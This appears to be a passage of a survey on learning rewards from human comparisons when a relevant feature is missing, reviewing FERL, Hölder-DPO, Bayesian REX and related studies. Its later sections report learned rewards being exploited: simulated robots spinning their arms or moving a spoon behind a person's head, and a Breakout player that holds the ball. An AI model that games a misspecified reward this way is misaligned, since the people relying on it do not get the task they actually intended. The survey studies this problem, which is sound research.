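If the robot starts out treating w and −w as equally likely, a single comparison gives it no information about β, because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 and so either answer has probability one half at every value of β. The robot can learn about β only from the agreement among many answers. A single demonstration can be informative because the person has chosen one path from an enormous number, and the robot can check whether any of its candidate weights would have favoured that path.

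Even with many answers, β does not reliably show whether the learned weights are right. When the laptop feature is independent of the visible features, the learned weights keep their correct ratio, and β is about 1.40. When the laptop feature always equals clearance, the robot learns to steer towards the table edge, but β is 1.41, so no threshold on β could separate the harmless case from the harmful one.

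A single β also can't discount some answers and keep others. To do that, the robot needs a separate β for each session, with the weights shared between sessions. Suppose the owner compares wide paths with narrow ones of equal length, first at an empty table and then at one where half the wide paths cross the laptop. The empty table gives a clearance weight of 2 and the laptop table 0.30, so if β is 1 for the first session, it is 0.15 for the second. If *all* the wide paths cross the laptop, the second session gives a negative clearance weight. The best nonnegative β for that session is then zero, so the robot ignores it, as this view recommends.

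But this depends on how many answers each session contains. Ignoring the laptop session lowers the log-likelihood by 0.11 per answer in that session, and ignoring the empty-table session lowers it by 0.33 per answer. Once the laptop session is about three times as large, the best fit treats its misleading answers as reliable and dismisses the good ones from the empty table. The robot discounts answers that disagree with most of its data, even if most of its data is misleading.

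### Voting on batches of answers

In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep a set of candidate reward functions and remove the ones that disagree with the judge, rather than weighting answers by probability. If one answer were enough to remove a candidate, a single mistake could permanently remove the true reward. They therefore collect answers in batches, usually of ten, and give each candidate one vote for every answer it agrees with. A candidate survives if it gets at least (1 − γ) of the votes, rounded down, where γ is the largest share of false answers the designer expects in a batch. With γ = 0.2, a candidate needs eight votes out of ten, so the true reward always survives if no batch has more than two false answers.

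The method queries only pairs on which the surviving candidates disagree, so either answer removes some of them. The candidates are neural networks. The judge was a program that ranked motions by a known reward, and a random selection of its answers in each batch was flipped. The baseline was the reward-learning part of PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives average scores over five runs on three simulated control tasks, by share of false answers.

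| Task (score with the true reward) | Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up (149) | Baseline | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walker (473) | Baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid stand-up (210) | Baseline | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

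The gap at 30% is large on all three tasks. However, the experimenters set γ to the actual rate of false answers, which nobody would know in practice. A separate test on the walker suggests that overestimating this rate is fairly safe. With 20% false answers, γ = 0.3 worked about as well as γ = 0.2, while γ = 0 did much worse.

The guarantee also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, and a missing feature breaks this assumption. Suppose the cup's owner never makes a mistake, and whether a path crosses the laptop is independent of the visible features. On pairs with a visible reward difference of 2, she goes against the correct visible weights whenever only the path with the higher visible reward crosses the laptop, which happens 22% of the time. With γ = 0.2, a batch of ten such pairs has a 39% chance of cutting those weights. The chance that they remain after five batches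 is 8%, and the method never restores weights it has cut. Raising γ to 0.3 lowers the risk per batch to 16%.

### Flipped labels in language models

Preference data for language models come from many judges, and some labels are reversed. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) addresses this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward difference z then reflects how far training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The paper's variant, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence of a flipped label by σ(z)^γ, where γ is here a tuning constant with a default of 2. At z = −5, this reduces the ordinary factor of 0.99 to about 0.00004.

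Statisticians call a method *redescending* if a bad data point's influence falls to zero as the point gets more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues claim to prove that no existing alignment method has this property, but their theorem covers only five losses: DPO and its variants IPO, C-DPO, R-DPO and Dr. DPO. It does not cover the lapse likelihood, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. With a linear reward, the lapse likelihood is redescending, because its factor falls exponentially as z becomes more negative. C-DPO looks similar, but it mixes the *logarithms* of the two probabilities, while the lapse likelihood mixes the probabilities themselves. With a 5% flip rate (ε = 0.1), the C-DPO factor at z = −5 is 0.94, compared with 0.11 for the lapse likelihood.

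Hölder-DPO can also estimate how many labels are wrong. If the fit ignores flipped labels, it matches only the clean share of the data, and an extra scaling parameter can measure that share. The method then flags the least probable labels as mistakes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. With γ = 2, the method estimated that 24% were flipped, and 93% of the labels it flagged had been. The estimate ranged from 24% to 44% as γ went from 1 to 8, so it depends a good deal on γ, and nobody can check that setting without knowing how many labels are wrong. The method did better at training. With 40% of labels flipped in a multilingual chat dataset, GPT-4 preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time after training with Hölder-DPO, compared with 58% after DPO and 61% after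 Dr. DPO.

The method estimated that about 25% of the labels were bad in a widely used set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with no artificial flips added. Removing the flagged labels improved every training method the researchers tried. But when they read the removed examples, they found many requests that a model should refuse, but for which both answers gave the information. People may well have ranked such pairs by different standards. Some of those labels could reflect a consideration that the model failed to represent, in which case deleting them would remove the evidence for it.

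Deletion is also risky when the noise is ordinary. In a hundred comparisons of paths A and B, the cup's owner picks B about 27 times. Removing the 27 least probable answers would leave only choices of A, so she would look perfectly consistent and the estimated reward difference would be infinite.

Ordinary noise may not need special treatment. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, with the standard loss. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the judge scored the pick. The largest improvement grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of them, but the improvement still grew roughly with √(log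 M), with a slightly looser fit (R² of 0.95 instead of 0.99 for the smallest model). Progress is slow with or without this noise, since √(log M) rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. The noise averaged out because it was independent of everything else, whereas the effect of a laptop in the middle of the table would not average out.

### Caution never supplies the missing feature

The main objection to this view is that a cautious robot still doesn't do what the person wants. However well it discounts the owner's puzzling answers, it will keep carrying her coffee over the laptop. The arm study hints at this too. Participants noticed less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but their ratings of whether it did the task as they wanted did not differ significantly. If the robot keeps discounting a person's corrections of the same fault, she may reasonably conclude that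 it is broken.

The method also fails to reduce trust in a choice when a visible feature can stand in for the missing one, as when the arm confused avoiding a body with avoiding a laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. They expect it to get worse with more expressive models, because some hypothesis in such a model can nearly always explain the input.

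They reply that caution limits the damage until the robot has better features, and that they never offered it as a substitute for them. A low β under every hypothesis is also a useful warning. The robot could respond by stopping to ask for clarification, or by switching to a richer model that needs more data. They also argue that when features stand in for one another, a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all the input if the input is more varied. Their own data lend this some support, since the robot's confidence in the laptop explanation fell when it combined all twelve demonstrations, including those that ignored the laptop.

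This seems a fair defence of caution as a temporary measure, but the warning is only useful if the robot can act on it. If the robot stops to ask the owner what is wrong, she may say it is the laptop. The robot has no feature for the laptop, so it can't use her answer unless she can also teach it one.

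## Second view: ask people to teach the missing feature

When the cup's owner says that the problem is the laptop, the robot has a word for the problem but still lacks the feature, a function that takes in the positions of the arm and the objects and returns a number, such as how far the cup is over the laptop. On the second view, the robot should ask her to teach it this function before it goes back to asking how much the feature matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL; Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this on a robot arm. It builds on Bobu's earlier work on situational confidence, in which the robot could notice a push it couldn't explain but could only ignore it or stop.

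### Why whole paths teach features slowly

Paths A and B differ in minutes, clearance and whether they cross the laptop. When the owner compares them, her answer gives at most one bit of information about the weighted sum of all three features. If the robot doesn't know what the third feature is, it also has to use that bit to choose among a huge number of possible functions.

Demonstrations contain more information, but they mix features in the same way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022), an extended version of the 2021 paper, gives the example of a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From that one path, the robot could also conclude that she wants the cup upright or that she likes curved paths. Good demonstrations also leave out the most useful states, because someone who dislikes having cups over her laptop will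 not move one there.

Bobu and her co-authors ask for an ordering, which a person can give by moving the arm. The robot could instead ask for numbers, such as how strongly the feature is present at a given position, but it would need very many of them, and people are unreliable at estimating them precisely.

### From a hand movement to a feature

When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates β for the push, as in the first view. If β is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses and asks for *feature traces*. In each trace, the person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the cup directly above its middle and moves the cup outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

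The robot turns each trace into ordered pairs of states, assuming that the feature is stronger in the earlier state of each pair. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 paper, gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. These pairs are not independent, since they come from only ten movements, but the person means all of them to be about the laptop.

A neural network φ then learns to score states. The probability that state s has more of the feature than state s′ is

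P(s over s′) = σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

and training minimises −log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)), summed over the ordered pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss from earlier, with a feature in place of the reward.

Each ordered pair compares states within a single trace, so the network could give one trace scores that fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and another scores that fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though both start above the middle of the laptop. The robot therefore also pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other, and the end of each with the end of every other. The loss on these pairs is smallest when the network gives both states the same score. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, so the training gives them extra weight.

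The robot adds the finished feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that it could not explain. It works out the path that the push implies and moves the weights along the change in features:

w ← w + α(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(old path))

Here Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the step size. (The papers use a minus sign, which is correct if the weights measure cost.) In practice, the robot changes only the new feature's weight at this point, because people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. It then plans a new path.

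The same model of choice therefore applies to comparisons of both states and paths. A label on a pair of states records which one has more of the feature, whether or not that is good. When the comparison is between paths, the label records which is better, and this determines the feature's weight, including its sign. The update from a push comes from the first view's model of demonstrations, which reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two possible paths.

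The ordinary model estimates the size of a difference from how often people contradict themselves, and this weakness carries over to traces. The pairs within a trace never contradict each other, so they determine the order of the states but not the spacing of their feature values. The same pairs fit both a laptop feature that fades steadily over 30 centimetres and one that stays high for 20 centimetres and then drops sharply. These features could lead to quite different paths. Which one the network learns depends on its design, its training, and how evenly the person moved the arm.

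Once the robot has a feature for the laptop, the owner's old answers become useful. In the earlier example, she picked A in 12 of 100 comparisons with B and in 12 of 100 with C. The robot has three weights to find, so it needs a third question. It can ask her to choose between A and D, which differ only in that A crosses the laptop. With her true weights, she would pick A about 5 times in 100. Solving for the weights then gives −0.95 for time, +1.90 for clearance and −2.94 for the laptop, close to the true values of −1, +2 and −3.

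### Tests on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues first had an expert who knew how the algorithm worked teach a seven-jointed robot arm six features. The features included height above the table, whether the cup was upright, and distance from a person, with more room in front than to the side. For most features, the network's input was 27 numbers giving the positions of the joints and objects. The researchers then compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 random arm positions, many of them far from any trace.

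The learned features matched the true ones much more closely than an untrained network did (p < 0.0001). Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table or the laptop. The network learned only the general shape of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. When the researchers cut the input to the nine numbers that mattered, the network learned the details too.

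This is a version of the correlated-feature problem from earlier. When a person moves the arm away from a laptop, many coordinates change together, and the network can learn to rely on the wrong ones. Training on positions and orientations together caused so much trouble that the main experiments used only one or the other for each feature. An automatic rule for choosing between them was right about 85% of the time.

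Twelve people new to the method then taught three of the features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and the difference from the expert's was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Those who taught better than average on all three features were more confident that they had succeeded, even before seeing the results (p = 0.001). People may therefore have some idea of when their teaching has gone wrong.

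The more important question is whether taught features lead to better rewards. The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network reward on demonstrations and must also learn the features from them. In the tests with one missing feature, it was also given the features the robot already knew. The demonstrations averaged 61 to 64 states each, about twice as many as the traces. Bobu and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one across the same kind of random arm positions.

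| Features to learn | Who taught them | FERL's data | Baseline's data | Lower reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with two known | Expert | Up to 10 traces, plus corrections | Up to 10 demonstrations | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
| One, with two known | Novices in a simulator | 10 traces, plus expert corrections | Expert demonstrations on the real arm | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
| One to three, none known | Expert | Up to 10 traces per feature, plus 1 to 3 demonstrations | Up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations | FERL (p < 0.0001) |
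| One to three, none known | Novices in a simulator | 10 traces per feature, plus expert demonstrations | Expert demonstrations on the real arm | No significant difference |

With one missing feature, the baseline didn't improve steadily with more demonstrations, and its results depended heavily on which ones it received. But it eventually learned a good reward when only height above the table mattered.

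Better rewards also tended to produce better paths, but the evidence is weaker when the robot starts with no features. Across all three of those tasks, the difference in path quality was not significant. It became significant when the researchers dropped the easiest task. They report p = 0.0097, although their test statistic implies a value nearer 0.017.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for this view. Bobu and colleagues point out that the comparison was unfair to the novices, who had to move a three-dimensional arm with a mouse, while the baseline learned from an expert on the real robot. But the novices had the same handicap in the second row, where FERL still won. A robot seems able to cope with one roughly taught feature alongside two accurate ones, but not with a reward made entirely of rough features.

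### Doing without named features

The method in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) is a stronger alternative than a baseline that learns only from demonstrations. It trains a neural network reward on several kinds of input and doesn't need a list of features, although the network can use one if it exists.

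Preferences are already comparisons, and the robot turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons too. For a demonstration, it generates slightly deformed copies of the path, and the network learns to score the original above the copies. A corrected stretch of motion should score higher than the stretch it replaced and higher than deformed versions of the correction. The robot applies the Bradley-Terry loss to all three types of input and adds up the losses. It trains three networks this way and can ask people about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree.

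One experiment compared Mehta and Losey's method with FERL and with Coactive, a method that assumes it already has every relevant feature. Ten simulated people taught a six-jointed arm to reach a goal while staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop or keeping a cup upright. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections, and FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature. The table shows how Mehta and Losey's method did by the end, measured by regret, which is how far the true reward of the robot's path fell short of the best path's.

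| Features available | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No significant difference | Worse than FERL, similar to Coactive | Worse than both |
| One missing | Better than FERL, similar to Coactive | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

This is a serious challenge to FERL, which did worse with a missing feature despite the extra teaching. However, Mehta and Losey scored the path for the task the robot was learning, while Bobu and colleagues checked the reward throughout the arm's reach. A separately taught feature should help most in situations unlike the training data, and Mehta and Losey's measure may not capture that benefit. Their teachers in this experiment were also simulated and knew the true reward. In a separate study, 15 real people taught the robot with only six inputs per method, and the new method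 did better than at least two of its three rivals on every task. But none of those rivals used features, so the study is little help in deciding whether people should teach features.

Another of their experiments shows how comparisons can do harm when a feature is missing. Each of 500 simulated people gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which path was better. DemPref, a method that fits weights to known features, did better than the featureless network when it was given all three relevant features. When it was given only two, its paths got worse as more answers came in, because it treated answers about the missing feature as information about the other two, and DemPref ended up with higher regret than the featureless network.

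Neither approach can learn a feature from information that the robot doesn't have. Bobu and colleagues assume that the robot already knows where the objects are, perhaps from a camera. If the laptop's position is not in the input, the robot can't learn to avoid the laptop wherever it is, no matter how many traces or comparisons people provide.

### Describing the feature in words

Saying "keep away from my laptop" is easier than guiding a robot arm away from it ten times. Several recent projects use language this way, but only some can add a feature. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines a physical correction with a spoken explanation. The explanation can help the robot interpret a push, but the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has.

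*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot start the conversation. The robot checks how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If she always keeps the cup upright but carries it past the laptop at very different distances, she may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about the distance. Demonstrations cannot distinguish these explanations because the model gives each feature its own β, and the scale problem from the first section therefore arises separately for each feature.

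The robot judges whether the variation is unusually large by comparing it with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. Merker and colleagues report that these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. But they assume a list of candidate features already exists, and use a language model to estimate which ones are likely to matter. The method therefore helps only with features on the list that people have neglected to demonstrate.

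*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further and has a language model write the feature. Its system, FLEX, takes a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and prompts the model to check whether the existing features cover it. If they don't, the model proposes a new feature and writes code to compute it. The model may then broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, and remove any that now seem irrelevant. FLEX still learns the weights from demonstrations, on the reasoning that language is better for specifying which features matter than how much each one matters.

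The tests covered a small grid world, a simulated seven-jointed arm and a study using people's corrections and demonstrations. Scores ran from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. In the grid world, an earlier method called ALGAE, which can only add features, scored 1.00 when the robot only needed to add features, 0.59 when it needed to broaden an existing one, and 0.77 when it needed to do both. According to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, FLEX earned consistently higher rewards than other ways of editing features.

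ALGAE's perfect score suggests that a language model can easily supply a missing feature when the person names the object and the program has a description of it. Deciding which objects the feature should cover seems harder, since the owner may want the cup kept away from her laptop but not mind it passing over an old calculator. Removing features is riskier still, because if the model wrongly removes one that matters, the system is again missing a relevant feature.

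### Knowing what to teach and when to ask

All of this assumes that people know what is bothering them. Bobu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable after a correction, since the person must have been trying to correct something. But their study didn't test the assumption, because the experimenters told participants which features to teach and explained them. All twelve participants also had a technical background. We don't yet know whether people can teach a feature that they have noticed only by disliking a robot's behaviour.

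A person may know what she wants but be unable to demonstrate it. The 2021 paper gives comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract for a trace. Sharp limits are also awkward to trace, because a trace is supposed to show a gradual change. Some features have no simple path from strong to weak, and the feature for passing between two objects needed numerical ratings for some of its traces. Describing a feature in words avoids the need for a physical demonstration, but "make it more comfortable" doesn't specify what a program should measure.

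The robot also has to know when to ask. FERL asks only when β is low, so it never asks about the laptop if clearance can stand in for it. A robot could also make the opposite mistake and ask about a feature it already has. Asking for traces from the people who lowered the cup gradually in the earlier arm study, for example, would waste their time and might teach the robot a second, rougher copy of that feature. Neither FERL paper reports how often the detection step makes either mistake.

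Spoken corrections avoid some of this difficulty because the person notices the mistake herself. In FLEX, the language model only has to check whether the existing features cover what she said. But she can't correct the robot until she sees it do something wrong, which may not happen until the laptop is in a different place.

Bobu and colleagues suggest checking a new feature by estimating β again, to see whether the robot can now explain the original input, or by showing the person what it has learned and letting her reject it. Both checks would catch some bad features, but they can be used only after somebody has realised that a feature is missing and tried to teach it. Someone who can do neither can often still say which of two paths she prefers, so it would be useful if the robot could learn the feature from those answers alone.

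## Third view: learn the features from the comparisons

On the third view, the robot feeds everything it can measure into a neural network and trains the network on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. The network learns its own features during training, without anyone listing or teaching them, and its last layer computes a reward that is linear in those features.

Learning the features from comparisons is attractive because the cup's owner doesn't need to know what bothers her. Paths A and D take the same time and keep the same clearance, but only A crosses the laptop. A model that uses only time and clearance has to predict that she picks each path half the time, which gives an average loss of 0.69 per answer. She picks A about 5% of the time, and a model that predicts this has an average loss of 0.19. If the input includes the laptop's position, training pushes the network towards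 learning some feature that separates the two paths, even if nobody has thought of the laptop.

Each answer provides only one bit, which is very little information for choosing a function. This concern also motivated feature traces. One response is to learn most of the features from data that doesn't require a judge, and use the comparisons to learn the weights.

### Learning the features before the weights

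Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, do this with a method called Bayesian REX, short for reward extrapolation. They tested it on Atari games, where a network φ turns the current state of the screen into 64 numbers. Four of its training tasks use only recordings of play:

- work out which action the player took between one state and the next
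- predict the next state from the current one and the action
- estimate how far apart in time two states are
- reconstruct the screen from the 64 numbers

A fifth task uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss on ranked recordings. Training on all five worked better than training on the comparisons alone or on the other four tasks alone.

The method then freezes φ and uses its outputs as features, so the reward of a state is w·φ(s). Adding up φ over a recording τ gives a vector Φ(τ), and the recording's total reward is w·Φ(τ). This is the linear model from the first section, so the robot can keep a posterior over w. It computes each Φ once, and testing a new w then takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons among 12 recordings, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 weight vectors in about five minutes on an ordinary computer. Older Bayesian methods must find the best behaviour under every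 candidate reward, which for these games would take over ten hours per sample.

They then trained players on the average reward from the posterior. The learner had no access to the game's score, but the ranking of the recordings came from the true scores, so it contained no errors. T-REX, an earlier method, fits a single network to the same comparisons.

| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX | T-REX |
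|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 |

The players beat the best recording in every game, so the network had clearly learned something about what makes for a good score.

The posterior is also meant to help detect when a learned reward can't be trusted. In Beam Rider, longer games tended to have higher scores, so Brown and colleagues tested a player that does nothing and survives until the emulator times out. Its true score is 0, but its value under the posterior's average reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a competent player. The fifth percentile of its value across the posterior was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent player, so a cautious designer would have rejected it.

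The same check did much worse in Breakout. A player that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, slightly above the 0.5 of a weak player that scored some points. The best player, with a true score of 401, had a fifth percentile of −370. Brown and colleagues suggest that this player hit layers of bricks that no recording had reached, so the comparisons couldn't show whether hitting them was good.

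We should expect such trouble because the differences between 12 recordings span at most 11 dimensions, while the reward has 64 weights. The comparisons therefore provide no evidence about the weights in at least 53 directions, however many times the judge answers. Unlike a single best estimate, the posterior can represent this uncertainty, but it can't represent a property that φ has dropped.

Adding one recording of each doubtful Breakout player to the ranking corrected both predictions. The fifth percentile rose to 289 for the good player and fell to −13.5 for the one that held the ball. This is encouraging, but a person had to watch and rank the new behaviour.

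### What the theory promises

Language models allow a similar division of labour. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) train a small network to compute a reward from a fixed embedding, a vector of d numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and an answer. Most answers appear in only one comparison, so N answers typically come with N/2 comparisons, whereas rating N chess players separately takes at least on the order of N log N games. They explain that the network can still learn from so few comparisons because similar answers have similar embeddings, so each comparison also provides evidence about other answers.

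Their theorem assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and that choice probabilities are rarely very close to 0 or 1. If training also gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows. Over most of the embedding space, the reward differences converge too. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the error shrinks like

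n^(−a/(a + d))

where a is larger for smoother rewards and for data with fewer extreme probabilities.

This is slow when d is large. Gemma 2B, one of the models they used, has embeddings of 2,048 numbers. If a is 4, the exponent is about −0.002, and halving this term would take 2⁵¹³ times as many comparisons. Learning can be much faster than the bound, for example if the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding. But the theorem doesn't explain why a network would do well with 40,000 comparisons.

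An error in probability also grows by a factor of roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) when it is converted to an error in reward. The factor is 4 when the two answers have equal rewards and about 57 when their rewards differ by 4. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the reward depends only on the embedding. If two answers have the same embedding but different rewards, as A and D do in the two-feature model, the theorem doesn't apply.

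Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model can do its job without getting the probabilities right. They call a learned reward r̂ *order consistent* with the true reward r if, for any two outcomes 1 and 2,

(r̂(1) − r̂(2)) × (r(1) − r(2)) > 0

An order-consistent reward is enough for picking the best of several answers, but not when rewards add up over time. For example, replacing momentary rewards of 0, 1 and 3 with 0, 2 and 3 keeps their order but can change which path is better. A path that earns 1 twice originally totals 2, less than the 3 for a path that earns 0 and then 3. After the replacement, the first path totals 4 and the second still totals 3.

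A model can provably become order consistent by matching noisy labels, but the guarantee is weak. If the model agrees with 99.75% of new labels and the judge is right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the model is guaranteed to order at least 75% of pairs correctly. Judges in preference data commonly get a third of pairs wrong, and no model could agree with nearly enough of their new labels for the guarantee to apply.

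Order consistency suggests a simpler way to train. One can train an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won or lost, without seeing the answer it was compared with, and use the classifier's log odds as the reward. Sun and colleagues compared this with the Bradley-Terry loss in over 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. An existing reward model acted as the judge, with error rates from 5% to 38%. Each trained model picked the best of 500 answers, and the judge scored the pick.

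The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry loss at every number of labels tried, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Comparing answers to *different* prompts also helped, mainly because two random answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, which makes them hard to label correctly. Such comparisons would also determine the constant for each prompt, which ordinary comparisons cannot. However, people might have difficulty comparing a recipe with a legal explanation, while a simulated judge does not.

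These runs provide good evidence about noise but little about missing features, because the judge scored only the text used to compute the learners' embeddings.

### Accurate on comparisons, bad in practice

The strongest evidence against this view comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained networks on comparisons, tested them on new ones, and then trained a simulated robot to maximise the learned reward. The robot had to reach a target with a two-jointed arm, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. In the main experiment, the network's input contained everything the true reward depended on, and each task had 52,326 comparisons, all labelled without error.

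| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the robot doesn't explain the failures, because the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while a robot trained on the true reward scored 124.

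The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the comparisons, faster joint movement was correlated with a slightly higher true reward, so the network gave joint speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected predictions on ordinary motions, but a robot that maximises the reward can make the speed very large. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Nearly all the training motions approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a lower signed distance from the spoon to the mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

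This is how optimisation turns a small error into a large one. New comparisons drawn from the same motions can't reveal the error, because those motions include no spinning arms and few spoons behind heads.

Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Removing *distractors*, inputs such as joint speeds that the true reward ignores, greatly improved reaching but didn't help feeding. The main problem in feeding was a relevant input that the network used incorrectly.

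Noise in the labels made behaviour much worse while barely affecting accuracy. A simulated judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Some of the resulting networks were at least as accurate on new comparisons as those trained on perfect labels, but led to far worse behaviour. One network with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

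In the most relevant test, the researchers removed a feature, the food, from the network's input. Success in one version of the feeding set-up fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the *true* reward, so it could do the task without seeing the food. It only needed a reward that took the food into account.

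The scratching task supports the second view. A scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact, and limited force. The network received all the measurements that define a scratch but failed to combine them into the right feature, and neither more data nor a larger network fixed this. It performed much better when the researchers gave it an input that indicated whether a scratch had happened.

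These results may not generalise widely. The networks were small and trained from scratch, without the kind of pre-training that Bayesian REX uses. The data also contained less information than the number of comparisons suggests. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs among 324 motions, and with perfect labels they amount to one ranking of those motions, which is at most about 2,240 bits, or 0.04 bits per comparison. More motions did help with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success at scratching stayed close to zero.

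Two obvious remedies failed. Penalising the robot for straying from the training motions made things worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too. The researchers also repeatedly collected comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and retrained both the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds with ten new motions each, the behaviour was still poor. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues improved the predictions by adding two recordings, but they didn't train another player on the corrected reward.

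### Choosing comparisons that break a correlation

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked at whether better questions could help when the robot can't collect new behaviour. In some of their six grid-world tasks, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent is moving and settles when the agent stops. Good runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so calm water predicts success, even though stopping anywhere would calm it.

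The IMPEC method picks the run whose place in a ranking would reveal the most about the network's weights, then finds that place by having the judge compare the run with others already ranked. If the new run beats one of them, the method infers that it also beats everything ranked lower, so a few answers yield many labels. But one wrong answer can yield many wrong labels, and the experiments kept noise low.

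Across 25 repetitions of one test, the agent failed twice with IMPEC and six times with ordinary training (p = 0.08). IMPEC had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, but the improvement over ordinary training was clearly significant on only one (p = 0.01). Choosing individual pairs by information gain, as Biyik and colleagues do for linear rewards, did no better than choosing them at random.

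Asking more questions also worked eventually. Ordinary training still failed sometimes with 900 answers, but with 1,500 it was about as reliable as IMPEC was with 300. More data helped here, despite the earlier point that it can't fix a correlated feature, because some runs in the dataset broke the correlation and a larger sample contained more of them. If calm water had always meant success, no number of questions about those runs would have helped.

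### When a learned reward supports new predictions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give a more general account, using ideas from causal inference. A reward model has to predict what people would choose if they saw answers that nobody has shown them. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask how a patient would have done on a treatment she didn't receive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list four assumptions that together make such predictions possible:

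- The recorded choice is the one the person would make when shown that pair.
- The pairs a person sees are unrelated to what she would prefer.
- The reward depends on the prompt and answer only through some set of underlying features.
- Every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data.

Under these assumptions, the expected choice for a new pair equals the average choice among observed pairs with the same features. The third assumption is called latent sufficiency and the fourth latent positivity. Latent positivity fails if the laptop is always in the middle of the table, because no path in the data has a wide clearance without passing over the laptop.

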